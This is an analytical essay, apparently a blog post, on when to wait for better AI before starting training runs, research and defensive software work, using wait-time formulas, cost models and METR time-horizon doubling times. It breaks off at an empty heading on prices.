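| Start of the run | Length of the run (years) | Speed per dollar, compared with 2022 | Computation by 2030, compared with starting in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 2024 | 6 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Mid-2026 | 3.55 | 3.5 | 1.55 |
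| 2028 | 2 | 5.4 | 1.35 |
| 2029 | 1 | 7.1 | 0.9 |

### From 3.6 years to 6.5 months

Nobody has trained a model for 3.55 years. Better chips are only one reason to wait, because training methods also improve and get more out of the same chips. Sevilla and colleagues took their figure for this improvement from a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the computation needed for a given result had fallen 44-fold in seven years. That is a fall of about 1.7-fold a year, or a g of 0.54. The growth rates for chips and algorithms add, giving a combined g of 0.82 and a best run length of 1.2 years.

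Budgets were growing faster than either. Total computation in large training runs was doubling every 6.3 months, mostly because developers were spending about 2.8 times as much each year as the year before. A developer who waits can buy more chips as well as better ones.

| What improves while the developer waits | Can the developer add chips during the run? | Longest sensible run |
|---|---|---|
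| Chips | No | 3.6 years |
| Chips and budgets | Yes | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | No | 1.2 years |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets | Yes | 10.2 months |
| Chips and budgets | No | 9.1 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets | No | 6.5 months |

Budgets don't affect the second row because a developer who can add chips midway can spend new money as soon as it arrives, whether or not the run has begun. The only benefit of waiting is that the money already in hand buys better chips, so the answer goes back to 3.6 years.

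It falls to 10.2 months once algorithms improve too, because the report assumes that a run keeps the training method it started with. Most of the computation comes from chips that arrive late, when the budget is largest. A developer who starts later therefore loses little computation and can use a better algorithm for the whole run.

The original report put the last row at about two and a half months until a reader found the mistake in 2023, and parts of its text still give the old number. If that number had been right, several well-known runs would have exceeded the limit. Sevilla and colleagues added the 10.2-month case in May 2026.

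They expected real runs to be shorter than all these limits. A developer who can't foresee the next chip or the next budget is better off not committing for long. Hardware also breaks down. When Meta trained its OPT model on 128 linked machines, it couldn't keep the run going for more than a day or two before something needed repair.

Renting chips is a bigger problem for the formula. A developer can wait until just before the deadline and then rent a huge number for a short time, since training divides well among many chips. The report leaves this case out because the largest runs need too much of the world's capacity for anyone to rent it on short notice.

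The paper also has to defend the deadline, since most developers would accept a good model a month late. It argues that many laboratories start runs at different times, so the largest new model in any quarter will come from the laboratory whose run was closest to the best length. This holds only if the laboratories have similar budgets. A run half as long as the best one still gets 82% as much effective computation, so a laboratory with twice the money could easily have the largest model even if its run was far from the best length.

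### Nine months by 2027

In 2025 Epoch AI updated the estimates of how fast chips and algorithms improve. The estimate for chips hardly changed, at a factor of 1.35 a year, but the estimate for algorithms rose from a factor of 1.7 a year to 3, with a plausible range of 2 to 6. The combined g is now 1.4, which shortens the longest sensible run from 1.2 years to 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

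Across 38 large language models released since 2020, each among the five largest of its time, training time had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year. If that continued, runs would reach the limit in May 2027, though the estimate ranges from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs had accounted for about a third of the growth in computation since 2018. Once runs stopped getting longer, that growth would slow unless developers compensated with more chips.

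Epoch AI left budgets out of the update, reasoning that developers can now add new chips during a run. Adding chips removes the effect of budgets when only chips improve, but the 10.2-month case shows that budgets still matter when algorithms improve too. If budgets still grew as fast as in 2022, the equation behind that case would give about 6.6 months with the 2025 rates, two months less than the published 8.6. Budgets may not be growing that fast, so 8.6 months is better read as the top of the likely range than as its middle.

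### What 95 past runs show

Training runs could stay within the limit for reasons other than the one the formula gives. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested whether developers choose the length of their runs as the formula assumes. The work came out of a spring 2023 programme in which Epoch researchers mentored students from the Harvard AI Safety Team, so Epoch's own staff helped with the criticism.

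The author began with 746 training runs from Epoch's databases and discarded all but 95, usually because nobody had recorded how long the run took. The longest remaining run, from 2019, lasted 4,320 hours, or about six months. That is within Epoch's limits of 42.6, 9.1 and 6.5 months. The author also recalculated limits using a newer estimate of algorithmic progress. The run is within the recalculated limit of ten months and exceeds only the strictest one, which the newer estimate lowered from 6.5 months to 5.4.

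A developer who times a run to catch better hardware should be using recent chips, but in the same analysis the average run used a chip released 2.5 years earlier. That roughly halved the computation each dollar bought. The largest runs used chips that were three years old on average.

Developers also didn't seem to trade time against chip quality. If they had, the longer runs in any given year would tend to have started earlier, on worse chips. That pattern appears only in 2016, for which the data include just four runs. But longer runs got much more computation per dollar, even among the largest runs, so most developers could have gained by training for longer.

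This last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula predicts that longer runs get more computation per dollar up to the critical time, and nearly all of the 95 runs were far shorter than that. The result shows that developers' runs were much shorter than the best length, but it doesn't explain why.

The use of old chips is harder to explain. It is probably partly because developers already owned them, which the formula doesn't allow for. The formula counts the whole price of the chips toward one run, but companies also train other models on them or rent them out, so buying late costs much less than the formula assumes.

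Hardware also improves in jumps. New training chips appear every one or two years, and most runs are shorter than that. A developer who delays a three-month run by a month will usually start on the same chip. Sevilla and colleagues had expected these jumps to shift the best run length by only a few months, which is a small change to a 3.6-year run but a large one to a six-month run.

The author also emailed many researchers. Most didn't reply or said they couldn't share the information, but several people at EleutherAI, an open research group, answered. They said progress in chips and algorithms was too hard to predict to plan around. They also claimed that OpenAI had changed hardware in the middle of training GPT-4 and that this made the run longer. Changing hardware mid-run would be odd for a company that had timed its start to the hardware.

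The author was more than 95% confident that the formula did not describe how developers had chosen the length of their runs, and 85% confident that it would not describe their future choices. The limits themselves still seemed plausible to the author. Extending the trend in each year's longest run gave a longest run of 6.6 months in 2030, though the author warned that this number should be treated with a lot of caution.

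In a comment on the post, an Epoch researcher conceded much of this. As the researcher understood it, developers mostly weigh how much the model is still improving against the attention and market share they lose by releasing it late. The researcher still expected a limit of about a year to hold as long as chips and algorithms keep improving at recent rates.

### How long runs last in 2026

The same reply put recent large runs at up to 90 days, with Meta's Llama 3 as the example. Companies rarely publish training times for their best models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026), OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, on 100,000 chips for 90 to 120 days. The article doesn't attribute the duration to OpenAI, so it is unconfirmed.

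If the newspaper's figure of three or four months for Astra's training run is right, runs have grown much less than Epoch AI expected. Epoch AI's trend, which reaches the 8.6-month limit in May 2027, would put runs at nearly seven months in September 2026, when Astra came out. If runs grew 1.4 times a year from Astra's length, they would reach the limit between the end of 2028 and late 2029. One newspaper's figure for one model is weak evidence, but it suggests that May 2027 is too early.

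Developers have been using more chips instead of training for longer. Infobae reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, expects OpenAI's next model to need 400,000 chips, four times as many as Astra.

A short run gives up less than one might think. For a fixed budget and deadline, a run of length L gets this share of the greatest possible effective computation:

(L/t_c) × e^(1 − L/t_c)

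With the critical time at 8.6 months, the shares are:

| Length of the run (months) | Share of the greatest possible effective computation |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 4 | 79% |
| 6 | 94% |
| 8.6 | 100% |
| 12 | 94% |
| 17 | 74% |

By this measure, a run like Astra's loses between a fifth and a third of what it could have had. Using four times as many chips would more than make up for that.

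The limit may also fall closer to the length of actual runs. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* describes a steep acceleration in 2026 in how well the company's models predict text they haven't seen. OpenAI credits this mostly to long-term investment in research and computing, so it doesn't measure algorithmic progress alone. But the paper also calls a burst of fundamental advances in training methods conceivable as soon as 2027. If algorithms began to improve tenfold a year, the longest sensible run would be 4.6 months, only a little longer than the run reported for Astra.

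### Do developers follow the calculation?

Developers keep their training runs within the formula's limit, but there is little sign that they use the formula. A four-month run is well below the critical time, so under the formula it should start at once, which is what a developer who had never heard of the formula would do anyway. A proper test would require a developer who wants a run that would take two years on the available chips and has to decide whether to wait for better ones. Developers avoid that decision by spreading the work over more chips, as Frenkel advised.

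AI companies keep training runs short mostly for reasons the formula leaves out. A company that already owns its chips and stops training after three months instead of 8.6 can sell its model more than five months earlier, though the model gets only about a third of the computation. Anthropic seems to value that time highly. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic's draft prospectus describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as necessary to remain competitive.

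Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says that a very large run can also keep a company's chips from other work for months. It adds that developers had found they could put more of their computing into models that had already been through the main stage of training, which for a time brought comparable gains at a tiny fraction of the cost.

The most basic assumption, that a run keeps the tools it started with, may be wrong too. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The longest training run* noted that developers regularly save half-trained models and can resume training them even after changing the training method. The commenter thought runs were short mainly because nobody had settled on the best model design and because researchers gain from publishing. A developer who can move a half-trained model to better chips and methods has much less reason to delay the start.

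Companies also choose their chips before the day a run begins. Anthropic has to book much of its computing capacity years ahead, before it knows how much its customers will use, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). According to the filing, Anthropic did put off training a powerful new model, but because of security concerns.

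## Finishing soonest or spending least effort

A company that finishes training a model sooner can start selling it sooner. A small team repairing software may care more about working fewer months on the project, and that goal leads to a later start.

If the team in the example project waits 8.8 months before starting, it finishes in month 17.5 instead of month 24, and it works for 8.7 months instead of 24. The wait saves more than 15 months of work, but the project finishes only 6.5 months sooner.

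Waiting continues to reduce the work a project needs long after it stops making the project finish sooner. A team that cared only about effort would never start, because waiting another month would always reduce the work. To avoid this incentive trap, the calculation has to count delay as a drawback.

### A resolution to postpone

Around New Year 2025, an AI safety researcher resolved in a post on the forum LessWrong not to start any big project without a clear reason for doing it now. AI tools were making research code much faster to write but helped much less with coming up with good ideas. He suggested assuming that coding time halves every year. He proposed that researchers explain in writing, before starting anything substantial, why the project has to happen this year rather than in two years, when it would take a quarter of the engineering time. Many ideas would then stay in a document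 until an AI agent could carry them out.

He tried this on five papers he had worked on in 2024, and three passed. One showed how to steal part of a commercial language model, a security flaw that couldn't wait. Another surveyed open problems in AI safety as a reference for other researchers. The third, on what makes a model refuse requests, had already led to useful work elsewhere.

The other two did badly. One team had to build a whole platform for a contest between people attacking and people defending language models, and the models it tested were soon out of date. He thought the same study would be easier and more relevant in 2026. The last paper, on checking AI forecasters for consistency, ran to 56 pages when a quick 15-page version might have been enough. He concluded that half of the papers were mistimed, though by his own notes it was two out of five, and the forecasting paper would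 have gained more from being smaller than from starting later.

The resolution has many exemptions. He would still do security work that loses value if it is late, work that other researchers need before they can continue, and work that builds lasting skills. He would also do studies of current AI systems that are relevant to an ongoing policy debate, and demonstrations meant to draw people into a new field, since ideas take time to spread.

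If coding time halves every year, the critical time is 17.3 months. A six-month project is well below that, so it finishes soonest if it starts now. After a one-year wait it would take three months and end in month 15, and after a two-year wait it would take six weeks and end in month 25.5. The two-year wait saves 4.5 months of work but delays the result by 19.5 months. His advice makes sense only for someone who cares much more about saving effort than about finishing soon.

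Ethan Mollick, who builds teaching games at the Wharton School, had mixed up the same two aims a year earlier, in One Useful Thing's *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation* (2024). He asked whether better AI would save more time than the wait took, which is a question about the finishing date, but his regrets were about effort. He and a board game designer had made a game that led teams through generating ideas, and they were planning an improved version when GPT-4 turned out to be better at generating ideas than most people. He replaced the game with a prompt that produced a few dozen ideas in a couple of minutes. He had also spent nearly a decade helping to build games and simulations that taught business skills, including the software for making them, and prompts could now do much of what that software did.

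### Counting both

Suppose that every month until the project is finished costs c, because the protection isn't there yet. Every month of work costs a further w, for the team's time. After a wait of s the work takes N × e^(−s/t_c), so

total cost = c × (s + N × e^(−s/t_c)) + w × N × e^(−s/t_c)

The slope with respect to s is

c − (c + w) × (N/t_c) × e^(−s/t_c)

and setting it to zero gives the best wait:

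s* = t_c × ln((1 + w/c) × N/t_c)

If w is zero, this is the astronomers' formula again. Otherwise the team should wait as if the project were (1 + w/c) times as long as it is. The work then takes t_c/(1 + w/c), which still doesn't depend on the size of the project.

For the example project, the results are:

| Cost of a month of work, compared with a month of delay | Best wait (months) | Working time (months) | Finished, counted from today (months) |
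|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.8 | 8.7 | 17.5 |
| Half | 12.3 | 5.8 | 18.1 |
| Equal | 14.8 | 4.3 | 19.2 |
| 2 times | 18.3 | 2.9 | 21.2 |
| 5 times | 24.3 | 1.4 | 25.8 |
| 10 times | 29.6 | 0.8 | 30.4 |

Between the first row and the third, the team's work halves and the project finishes only 1.7 months later, so a longer wait looks attractive even if the team gives effort only a little weight. Past a ratio of about 3.6, the best plan finishes later than a project started today with today's AI. A team that chooses such a plan is giving up time to save work, and it should be able to explain why the savings are worth the delay.

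Suppose the team costs $200,000 a month while it works and the missing protection does $200,000 of damage a month. Starting today costs $9.6 million in total. Waiting 8.8 months, which gives the earliest finish, costs $5.2 million, and waiting 14.8 months costs $4.7 million. The first 8.8 months of waiting provide nearly all of the saving, so a rough guess at the two monthly costs is good enough for a project this long.

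The decision to wait depends more on the relative costs of work and delay when a project is short. Waiting helps any project that would take longer than t_c/(1 + w/c) if started today, where t_c is the technology's doubling time divided by ln 2, w is the cost of a month of work, and c is the cost of a month of delay. With a six-month doubling time, this threshold is 8.7 months if work has no cost and 4.3 months if the two costs are equal. For the safety researcher's six-month project, with coding time halving every year, a month of work has to cost 1.9 times as much as a month of delay before any wait helps. The ratio has to reach 4.3 before waiting two years beats starting today, and two years is the best wait only when the ratio is 10.5.

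Ratios like that are plausible for some academic papers, which nobody urgently needs, and the researcher's exemptions exclude most of the work for which such ratios are implausible. Work on a security flaw, or on a tool that colleagues are waiting for, has a high c. Most defensive projects also have a high c while attackers are active, so his advice shouldn't be applied to them unchanged.

Delay can also do no harm until a certain date. *Postponing research can sometimes be the optimal decision* gives the invented example of a five-year study of how to exploit the natural resources of Uranus. Nobody can use the results until somebody can get there, so by the paper's reasoning, starting immediately is inefficient if a faster way of doing research will arrive in time. If nobody needed the example project until month 24, the team could start in month 22 and finish in under two months, but it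 would have no margin for error.

### Doing something else first

Most teams draw their salaries whether or not they have started the project, so the cost of a month's work on it is the value of whatever else they could have done in that time. A team with nothing else to do has a w close to zero and should aim for the earliest finish.

Researchers usually have more ideas than they can pursue, so postponing one project lets them start another sooner. A comment from October 2025, *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?*, recommends writing a detailed proposal for a big engineering project and then working on other things. It argues that finishing ten small projects in six months and then the big one in two may be better than spending seven months on the big one alone.

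Those figures assume very fast progress. For a seven-month project to shrink to two months in half a year, speed has to double about every 3.3 months. If it doubled every six months, the big project would still take three and a half months and end in month 9.5. If it doubled once a year, the project would end in month 11. Ten small projects might be worth a delay of two and a half or four months, but that is less clear than with a delay of one month.

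The order of the work matters even when nobody waits. Suppose a team has two projects that would each take six months if started today. One is all coding, and coding time halves every year. The other is all interviews, which AI doesn't shorten. If the team codes first, both projects are done after 12 months. If it interviews first, the coding takes only 4.2 months and both are done after 10.2. The critical time doesn't apply here, because the team works throughout. The only drawback of interviewing first is that the coding project finishes after 10.2 months instead of 6.

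So the New Year resolution is most convincing as advice about what order to do things in. Someone with a long list of tasks should start with the ones AI won't speed up and leave the rest for later. The resolution is a weaker reason for a team with one important job to put that job off.

A decade earlier, the philosopher Toby Ord made a broader case for the right order in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), which considers threats to humanity's survival or long-term future that may be decades away. Distant threats are hard to see clearly, so early research may address the wrong risk, a problem somebody would have solved anyway, or one that later tools make easy. Ord thought specific research done at the time could plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

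Other work is more valuable when done early. It helps to learn early that a whole field is heading the wrong way. Early training is useful for more years, and early money or recruits can multiply. Some research also has to go through many stages in sequence, though Ord was least certain how early these need to start. He recommended spending the decade to 2024 mostly on direction, skills and growth, and turning more to direct research after that. Citing him today as a reason to postpone direct work on AI applies his argument beyond that period.

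### What an early start teaches

The formula counts a month of work only as progress toward finishing the project, but people also learn from the work. Mollick qualified his regrets for this reason, saying that he could never have got an AI to help him build a game if he hadn't spent years building games himself. He also warned that waiting can become a "learning trap".

This can go into the calculation. Suppose that some early work during the wait cuts the rest of the project by a fraction f, whichever AI model does it in the end. The best wait then shortens by

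t_c × ln(1/(1 − f))

and the main stretch of work takes as long as before. For the example project with equal costs, early work that cuts the rest by a fifth shortens the wait by 1.9 months. The team still works for 4.3 months at the end, but it finishes in month 17.2 instead of month 19.2. Such early work is worth up to 1.9 months of the team's time, and work that cut the rest by half would be worth six. The size of the project makes no difference, provided it's long enough to be worth delaying at all.

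Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, reaches a similar rule for companies. In his model, a company can install a full AI system now, run a small pilot, or wait to see how good AI becomes and decide then. The pilot earns nothing itself, but it makes the company better at using AI. Running a pilot is better than waiting without one exactly when the expected value of that skill at the later decision exceeds the pilot's cost.

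In his worked example the pilot costs 0.12 (the units are arbitrary). If he expects AI to improve by 40%, the skill is worth only about 0.02 and the pilot loses money. If he expects 80%, the skill is worth 0.22, and at 140% it is worth 0.69. Faster progress therefore makes early learning more valuable, while making a full commitment look premature for a company whose installed system can't absorb later improvements.

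Tewari chose these numbers to illustrate the model and not from data, and one of them does a lot of the work. He assumes that a pilot teaches the company twice as much as running the full system would. If it taught only the same amount, his formulas would make the skill worth about 0.06 in the 80% case, half of what the pilot costs, and the company should simply wait. (He works for an investment firm that specialises in AI and business software, as he discloses.)

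How much skill will be worth later depends on how people and AI work together. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a LessWrong post from November 2025, compares two models. In the additive model, people do some of the research and AI does the rest, so human work matters less as the AI's share grows. In the multiplicative model, people direct and judge what the AI produces, so their understanding multiplies the value of all of it. If the AI contributes 9 units and a person contributes 1, doubling the person's contribution raises the total from 10 to 11 in the additive model and from 9 to 18 in the multiplicative one.

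The post's tenfold estimate for the later value of skill built today is a guess, not a measurement. One commenter disputes the premise, expecting human expertise to be a bottleneck only briefly, and would rather work on ways to check and control powerful AI, which help every project at once. Another reader finds AI useful only for questions whose answers he almost knows, because otherwise he can't spot wrong answers. His experience seems more relevant to defensive work, where someone has to notice faulty repairs that look correct.

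Some of what people learn soon stops being useful. In the 2026 blog post *Smart laziness*, xendo, a pseudonymous engineer at a large technology company, describes friends who spent the whole year building elaborate systems for managing AI agents. Much of this tooling worked around the weaknesses of the current models, and it was obsolete almost at once. Engineers who kept writing products, with modest help from AI, gained experience they could still use. This is one person's account, but it fits the formula, in which f counts only learning that stays useful when the model changes. That includes knowing which hospital systems break when they are updated, which will be useful for years, but may not include a trick for keeping this year's model on task.

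Early work can also show that a project isn't worth doing, but that is often not a strong reason to start at once. A month-long test that AI could speed up would take less than a week at the end of a 14.8-month wait, and the team would still have the result before the main work. Testing now is better if the result could change what the team does in the meantime. For example, the test might show that the flaws are far more common than anyone thought, in which case delay would do more harm and the best start date would be earlier. Testing now is also better if the test depends on getting data or talking to users, because it won't be much quicker later.

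Several writers who expect AI to do most of the safety research want people to prepare for that now. Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems that may not be trustworthy, published a plan for an imagined AI developer. Until AI speeds up the developer's own research more than about threefold, the plan puts most safety resources into preparation, including getting ready to obtain safety research from AI. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* also recommends building the infrastructure early, and quotes an estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He considers a year with AI that makes people three times as fast, followed by a year with AI that makes them ten times as fast. Delays in putting the AI to use and other difficulties might remove half of the benefit, leaving about six extra years' worth of work. If preparation recovered even a small part of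 that loss, it would make up for months of effort today.

Some of the work needs no preparation. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* distinguishes automating processes that people have already designed from automating research itself. Many of these existing processes can run on today's AI and improve safety directly, so a team gains little by waiting to automate them.

### Saving up for a late sprint

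A reader of the New Year resolution went further, arguing that if safety research gets easier as AI improves, the best time to do it is just before AI grows too strong to control, and researchers should save their effort until then. The reader worried, however, that they might misjudge the moment and start too late.

Starting an ordinary project late does fairly little harm under the formula. If a month of waiting counts the same as a month of work, a team that starts the example project six months after the best date loses the equivalent of about 1.7 months, and one that starts six months too early loses 2.7. A sprint is different because its work is worth nothing after a certain point.

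The longer a plan waits, the more it is set back if AI improves slowly. The next table shows when the example project ends if the team picks its start date expecting a six-month doubling time but the actual doubling time is 12 months.

| Wait before starting (months) | The aim that gives this wait | Finish if the doubling time is 6 months | Finish if it is 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, the team starts at once | 24 | 24 |
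| 8.8 | Earliest finish | 17.5 | 23.2 |
| 14.8 | Work costs as much as delay | 19.2 | 25.0 |
| 24.3 | Work costs 5 times as much | 25.8 | 30.2 |

The team that waited 14.8 months finishes only a month later than if it had started at once, and it still does 10 months of work instead of 24. The slower rate delays the team in the last row by more than four months, and that team was already going to finish late.

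Anyone who waits is also betting that they will be able to use the better model. *The AI Roadmap Priced In a Model That Doesn't Exist Yet* (2026), a blog post for people who build AI products, points out that launches can be delayed, held up by safety reviews or closed to most customers. A new model may also not work with existing software right away.

In an interview recorded in October 2025 for the podcast 80,000 Hours, Ajeya Cotra said she expects a "crunch time" when AI automates AI research and progress speeds up sharply. She was then a senior adviser at Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving. More than 80% of the money she was helping to give away paid people's salaries, but she suggested that within a few years most of it might be spent on AI that does the same kinds of work. A funder could keep billions in reserve for the crunch time.

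The companies might not sell their best models by then, or might charge too much because they need the chips themselves. She suggests that a funder could insure against high prices by owning chips or shares in chipmakers. She expects the best models to be on sale at least at the start of crunch time, since the leading companies are so closely matched, but she is very unsure what happens after that.

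Money is easier to save than a trained team's effort, so a funder has more reason to hold some back than a team has to sit idle. But a funder that has never paid for AI-run projects may be slow to start when it should. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra, said that as a funder he could imagine hesitating for fear of wasting $10 billion on a false alarm. Cotra agreed, and added that Open Philanthropy's approval process, in which junior staff persuade managers one layer at a time, might not suit a billion-dollar grant. She said "we absolutely shouldn't be waiting until crunch time to do anything at all." She wants grant recipients to keep testing how much of their work AI can already do, and to put more money in as soon as AI does some of that work well.

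## How fast AI is making defensive work quicker and cheaper

The example project uses a doubling time of six months to keep the arithmetic easy. A real team has to find its own figure, but no published series tracks the speed of defensive work. The nearest substitutes track how difficult a task AI can complete and how much a given result costs.

### Choosing a doubling time

The best-known series of measurements comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software and research tasks, then gave AI models the same tasks. Models succeed less often on longer tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people took, at which it succeeds half the time. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. The horizon of the leading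 models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

METR (2026) refitted the trend in January 2026 on a larger set of 228 tasks. The doubling time was 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. In later estimates, Anthropic puts the doubling time at roughly four months (*When AI builds itself*, 2026), and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, puts it at 4.2 months for the horizon at 80% success (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, 2026).

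Gundlach and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark result falls five- to tenfold a year. The table applies each of these figures to the example project as if it were a doubling in speed.

| Measure | Doubling time (months) | Critical time (months) | Best wait (months) | Finished, counted from today (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's horizon, models since 2024 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 7.3 | 11.6 |
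| Price falling tenfold a year | 3.6 | 5.2 | 8.0 | 13.2 |
| Later readings of the horizon | 4.0 | 5.8 | 8.2 | 14.0 |
| METR's horizon, models since 2023 | 4.3 | 6.2 | 8.4 | 14.6 |
| Price falling fivefold a year | 5.2 | 7.5 | 8.7 | 16.2 |
| METR's horizon, models since 2019 | 6.4 | 9.3 | 8.8 | 18.1 |

Across the rows, the finishing date varies by more than six months, but the best wait varies by only a month and a half. A team with a two-year project can plan to start in about eight months whichever row it believes. The choice of row affects whether to wait at all only for projects of between about four and nine months. Even at the fastest rate, a six-month project gains nine days by waiting, and a nine-month project gains about a month and a half.

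The choice of period affects the estimated doubling time more than measurement errors do. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that doubles every human time also doubles every horizon, so the growth rate stays the same. The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would distort the growth rate. METR has timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the others.

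Doubling the horizon may not be equally hard at every length, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. In METR's January figures, the horizon rose from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, and almost half of those doublings came before the 30-minute mark. The fits that start in 2023 or 2024 are therefore a little suspect as a guide to the next few years.

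However, progress may be speeding up. METR examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the example project's doubling time fell from six months to three, its best wait would shrink only from 8.8 months to 7.4.

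The public can't check that conclusion properly. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Four months is a reasonable doubling time for planning a long software project, and the 196-day figure can be used to check what happens if progress slows. Both figures need to be converted before they can be used to estimate how long the work will take.

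### Why a time horizon is not a speed

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long a human expert needs for it. A four-hour horizon therefore refers to four hours of human work, not to how long the AI works. On tasks they complete, AI agents are typically several times faster than people. When the horizon doubles, AI can complete tasks that were previously too hard for it, but it doesn't necessarily finish the older, easier tasks in half the time.

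For a project that today's AI can't do, the current duration with AI is effectively infinite, and the critical time is no help. The wait is the time until the horizon is long enough:

wait = h × log₂(horizon needed / horizon today)

Suppose a repair would take a skilled newcomer 32 hours, and the team wants AI to succeed 80% of the time. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, was about four hours, so the horizon has to double three times. That takes 12 months if it doubles every four months, but just under nine months at the fastest rate in the table and over 19 at the slowest. Here the wait is proportional to the doubling time, so an error in the doubling time changes the wait by the same percentage.

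The repair takes only four working days, far less than any critical time in the table, so if there is just one, somebody should do it by hand this week. A thousand of them would take five people more than three years, and waiting a year for a model that can do most of them becomes a serious option.

Some large jobs don't need a model with a long time horizon. METR points out that solving a thousand one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times, and that searching ten million words for a few items can be split up in the same way. So can most of the work of searching a large program for common flaws, so a team can often start that search with models that would fail at redesigning the program. Debugging a complex system is harder to split up, because each fix exposes problems that only someone who remembers the previous fixes can understand.

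Retrying a failed task doesn't always work. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A defensive team should therefore run a sample of its own tasks before deciding to wait. If the model fails most of them every time, more attempts with the same model won't help.

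### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most defensive work, with clear instructions and a program that can score the answer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The update included longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

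On this evidence, a doubling time from METR's chart applies better to repairing software flaws than to designing a detector. A repair team can often confirm a flaw by triggering it, and confirm a fix by trying to trigger the flaw again. Deciding which strange behaviour in a company's network deserves an alarm takes more judgment, and there is less to check the answer against.

Records from inside AI companies give a lower estimate of what AI can finish unaided. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), a report on its researchers' use of AI agents, found that the agents succeeded on 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. Their success rate on tasks lasting four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded on 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models.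 OpenAI cautions that part of the rise may come from researchers choosing different tasks to hand over.

The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, converts such records into horizons at 80% success. He gets about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap is expected, because METR times people who are new to a project, and someone who knows it well might be up to ten times faster. That still leaves a factor of three or four unexplained. Naam also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart predicts.

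OpenAI's success rates imply a rough speed of improvement. If a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one and the team retries until it succeeds, going from 23% to 46% halves the number of attempts per finished task, which is one doubling of efficiency in seven months. Because no success rate can exceed 100%, further gains of this kind can reduce the number of attempts by at most another factor of 2.2.

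The ceiling formula from the starship problem applies here. A curve that passes through both OpenAI figures and levels off at 100% has a critical time of 6.7 months. On that curve, the best wait for the example project is 4.4 months, and the project finishes in month 22, two months sooner than if it started immediately. The true gain is probably smaller, because the AI fails at some tasks no matter how often it tries them.

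### Half a million lines in eleven days

Success rates on short tasks don't measure how long a whole project takes, and few defensive projects have published even their start and end dates. One useful case is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. In July 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI to port 535,496 lines to Rust in 11 days, or nearly 49,000 lines a day. Rewriting code in Rust is one of the defensive projects described at the start.

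The two figures measure the size of the job and the calendar time it took. They can't be used to calculate a speed-up, because nobody ported the same code by hand or with an older model for comparison. They also leave out the hours people spent directing and checking the work, and the number of new mistakes the port introduced. For a defensive rewrite, the number of flaws before and after would be more useful than the number of lines.

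A planner who treats a horizon as a speed can get the wrong start date, as the port shows. If AI had been doubling in speed every four months, the job that took 11 days in July 2026 would have taken 5.8 months in March 2025. Since 5.8 months is the critical time, March 2025 would have been the best date to start, and the port would have been ready about ten months earlier than it was.

In March 2025 one of the strongest models was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of an hour. A port can be divided into files, so a short horizon is less of an obstacle than for a redesign. Still, it seems unlikely that anyone could have gotten a working program by running that model on half a million lines for six months. Sumner's project probably went from impractical to quick within a few model releases, a jump that a smooth curve of working times wouldn't show.

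Now that such a rewrite can take 11 days, a team with similar code has nothing to gain by waiting for a faster model.

### Waiting for lower prices

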